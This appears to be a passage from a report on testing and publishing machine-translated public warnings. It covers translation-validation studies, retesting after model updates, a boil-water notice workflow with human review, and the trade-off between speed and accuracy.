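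*Cross-cultural adaptation of the Health Education Impact Questionnaire*, a 2015 experiment by Epstein and colleagues, compared four French versions of one questionnaire, produced with and without back-translation and with and without an expert committee. Fifteen bilingual people ranked the versions made with a committee highest. More than 4,000 patients then each filled in one version, assigned at random, and the statistical properties of their answers were much the same for all four. Good statistics from a questionnaire are therefore weak evidence of a good translation. *Cultural adaptation and validation of the Attribution Questionnaire*, in which a Swedish team adapted a questionnaire about stigma, similarly reports that the team's committee, not back-translation, found the problems of meaning.

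Evidence also supports involving people who don't translate for a living. *Effects of Method of Translation of Patient-Reported Health Outcome Questionnaires*, by Hagell, Hedin and colleagues, compared two Swedish versions of an arthritis questionnaire. One was produced by translation and back-translation, and the other was drafted by a bilingual panel and revised by a lay panel. Twenty-three bilingual Swedes had no clear preference, but patients and lay people preferred the panels' wording. Participants rated wording, not comprehension, but the result suggests that ordinary readers notice things that bilingual people overlook.

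Testing the text on readers has the most direct support. Blair and Conrad cite three studies in which problems found in small rounds of interviews reappeared in the actual survey when nobody corrected them. But five to eight people are too few. *The devil is in the detail*, which draws on surveys in global health, found that new problems had largely stopped appearing after 20 to 25 people over three rounds.

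An agency translating a warning could drop harmonisation, whose main purpose is to let researchers pool answers from different countries. It should keep the explanation for translators, a committee that reads the translation itself, and the test with readers. The record of decisions is also worth keeping, because the agency will need it when something changes.

### When an old test no longer counts

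A test result applies only to the system, language variety, subject and kind of text tested. An agency is most likely to overlook a change in the model version, since a vendor can make it overnight. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can machine translation match human expertise?*, compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google Translate on questions for surgery patients, in tests from around August 2023. They scored word overlap with a human translation from 0 to 1. GPT-4 scored much higher than GPT-3.5 in Hungarian (0.71 against 0.47) but lower in Arabic (0.31 against 0.48). The tests used only 7 Hungarian and 19 Arabic questions, and word overlap is a crude measure. Still, an agency that had approved GPT-3.5 for Arabic would have had no grounds to assume that GPT-4 was safe.

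Changing the settings of the same model can also matter. When the Seattle team adapted Azure AI Translator with the hospital's own leaflets, one of the main differences was more complex language, which an earlier comprehension test would not have covered.

A translation needs to be tested with speakers of each new dialect, even if the wording stays the same. ISPOR's working group treated moving a questionnaire from Spain to Argentina as a separate task that deserved its own guidelines. Even an accurate translation can be dangerous if the hazard changes. If a chemical spill rather than bacteria contaminates the water, boiling may not help, and the tested boil-water notice would be the wrong message.

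Results for template text also may not carry over to free text, such as what a doctor types at the end of a shift. An accurate translation of "Boil water for one minute" does not guarantee an accurate translation of "Make sure it's had a good boil first".

To retest without starting again, the agency can keep a fixed set of a few hundred typical sentences with their approved translations. It can run the sentences through the system after every update, and at regular intervals in case the vendor doesn't announce one. Where the output is identical, the old rating still holds, so raters only need to read the sentences whose translations have changed. Updates don't affect translations the agency has already approved and stored, which is the main argument for templates.

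### A plan for the boil-water notice

New York City's emergency managers have over 2,000 professionally translated templates and issue warnings in 12 languages, according to Fordham. They test the templates with communities and revise them regularly. Santa Barbara County, California, builds messages from translated parts in a spreadsheet. People from local organisations check that the wording suits their communities, and the county records audio for Indigenous languages that have no written form. A small town could do something similar for its boil-water notice.

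Using a fixed template would start with rewriting the English to make clear that boiled water is safe to drink, for example: "Do not drink tap water in [area] unless you boil it first. Boil it for one minute, then let it cool. We will tell you when you can stop." Only the area changes, and staff choose it from a list. With 12 areas there are 12 possible notices in each language, so two bilingual raters can check them all. They then don't need the rule of three, which estimates the highest likely error rate when a sample contains no errors. The remaining translation risk is an error that both raters miss.

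Next, 30 readers per language answer the scenario questions. The town should recruit people with weak English and little schooling, because they are the most likely to have trouble with the message. At £20 a head, the rate used in the London trial, vouchers would cost £600 per language. If the wording changes and needs a second round of testing, that would cost another £600.

If one reader gives a dangerous answer, the town should interview that reader before deciding whether to reject the translation. If 2% of people choose the wrong answer through inattention, there is a 45% chance that at least one of 30 readers will do so even when the translation is perfect. If the reader can point to a word that misled them, the town changes it and tests the notice again with new readers.

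When the water tests positive, the town publishes the stored notice at once in every language. An hour later it may want to add something that no template covers: "Free bottled water is available at the Oak Street school from 6 pm. Do not give boiled tap water to babies under six months." For this new text, a faster routine could work as follows:

1. An employee writes short sentences and puts times and quantities in figures.
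2. The town's tested system translates them, and a program checks that every number, name and sentence is still there.
3. A different model, in a new chat, compares the translation with the English. It also translates the text back, and the employee checks each "not" and "until".
4. A bilingual reviewer on call reads any sentence that tells people what to do. Sentences about places and times can go out after the automatic checks.
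5. If the reviewer doesn't answer within 15 minutes, the town sends the places and times and holds the new instruction, unless waiting is clearly more dangerous.
6. A translator reviews everything the same day, and the town sends corrections through the same channels as the original.

The distinction in step 4 is based on the likely harm. A wrong opening time may send a family on a wasted trip, but a wrong instruction about babies could make a baby ill. The 15-minute limit is a judgement, and a tornado warning would need a shorter one. The exact limit matters less than the town setting it beforehand, so that a tired duty officer doesn't have to.

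### The dispute over speed

The sixth step would come too late for a flash flood. People who favour publishing at once argue that residents who can't read English get nothing from an English warning, and that even an imperfect translation will help most of them. The Weather Service publishes at once when warnings are urgent, and even the fastest professional translation would often be too late for these.

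Others argue that a fluent but wrong translation is worse than no message, because residents may follow it and then distrust the next warning. Fordham uses the Swiss evacuation error to argue for human oversight, and Hibbs and colleagues urge caution with unreviewed translations in languages such as Bengali. The federal rule on human review gives US hospitals less choice.

A simple calculation helps to locate the disagreement. Let $B$ be the average benefit of a correct translation over an English-only warning, and $C$ the average harm of a dangerously wrong translation, again compared with English only. Publishing without review does more good than harm on average if the chance of a dangerous error is below

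$$q = \frac{B}{B + C}$$

If 2% of messages are dangerous, publishing is better unless an error does more than 49 times as much harm as a correct translation does good. If 10% are dangerous, as in the five-sentence example, that threshold falls to 9 times. For a boil-water notice, $B$ is large because many people would otherwise drink the water, so the case for publishing quickly is strong. For an evacuation in which most residents would see the smoke and follow their neighbours, $B$ is small, but $C$ is large because a wrong translation could turn some of them back. A few minutes of review may then be worthwhile.

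Neither side has measured these quantities. Evidence that people die because of language barriers shows that they need translations, but not that an unreviewed translation would have saved them. Studies showing that machines make more errors than professionals compare machine translation with professional translation, which nobody can supply within the hour. The London trial, for example, had no group that received only the English booklet.

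A useful trial would give some readers the English warning only, some an unreviewed translation, and some a reviewed translation after a realistic delay. The English-only group should have their phones, because when an agency publishes no translation, many residents ask a relative or use a machine translation tool that the agency hasn't tested. Researchers should record who takes the right action, who takes a harmful one, who does nothing, and how long each person takes.

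Such a trial could be small if translation helps as much as its supporters believe. About 20 readers per group are enough to distinguish an 80% rate of correct action from a 40% rate. The trial could not measure rare reversals, because that requires raters to check thousands of sentences. The estimate of $q$ therefore has to come from raters, and the estimates of $B$ and $C$ from readers.

Trust would take longer to study. Researchers could send one group a fictional warning with a translation error and then a correction, a second group a correct translation, and a third group only the English version. Some weeks later, they would send all three groups another warning. If the first group is the least likely to act on it, errors do lasting harm to trust. The English-only group is included because people who keep getting warnings they can't read may also stop opening them.
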